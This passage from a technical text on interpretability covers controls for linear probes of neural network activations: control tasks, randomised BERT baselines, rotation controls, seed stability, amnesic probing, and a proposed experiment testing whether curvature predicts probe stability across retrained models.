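| Remove the property from the activations | The network uses it | A property that another component also supplies |

Shuffling the labels across examples shows how well a probe does by chance. The control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 instead give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on a control task only by memorising words, so if it does much better on the real task, that is evidence that it isn't just memorising.

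Untrained networks are often a stricter control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, with random weights. The probe predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with several randomised ones. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

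The paper also suggests controls that take less compute, such as randomising only part of the network or rotating the activations at random. But a random rotation doesn't work as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can undo it and reach the same accuracy. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons.

Reports that a probe is stable across seeds can be misleading if they don't specify what differed between seeds. A logistic probe with a penalty on squared coefficients has only one best fit for a given dataset. If we fit it five times to the same activations with different seeds, we learn only whether the fitting procedure converged. We need new examples to test whether the result repeats, and new training runs to test whether it holds after the network is retrained.

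Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing the directions that encode it and measuring how the predictions change. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) removes one direction after another until a linear probe can no longer predict the property. The Pythia-1B experiments show why such tests should also remove random directions as a control, since removing anything from a network may do some damage.

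### How could we test curvature directly?

The Pythia-1B study followed a single training run, so it can't show whether curvature predicts how much a probe result changes when we retrain the network. A direct test could work like this:

1. Train 20 small language models that differ only in their random seeds.
2. Choose about 40 combinations of a property and a layer. For each combination, standardise the activations, fit a probe in every model, and record how much its accuracy on new examples varies between the models.
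3. In one of the models, make many small random changes to the weights and keep those that barely alter the predictions. Refit the probes after each change, and record how much their accuracy varies.
4. Check whether the probes that vary most in step 3 are also the ones that vary most between models.

The third step measures how much a probe's result can change while the predictions stay the same, which the Fisher matrix does not measure. A version that needs less compute could use the Fisher matrix to choose directions that have little effect on the predictions, then calculate how fast the activations change along them.

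With 20 models, each estimate of the variation between models would typically be off by about 16%. With 40 combinations, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.16, or larger ones if the combinations are closely related.

Curvature is worth measuring only if it improves on predictions of a probe's stability from simpler measures, so it is important to compare them. A probe that is almost always right has little room to vary, so accuracy alone might predict stability fairly well. The variation between samples of examples and the probe's accuracy in an untrained model might also help.

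The test should also include networks that can learn different rules from the same data, such as the parentheses networks, because small changes around one solution are least likely to reveal a completely different one. If curvature passed the test, it would be most useful for large language models, which are too expensive to retrain just to check a probe.
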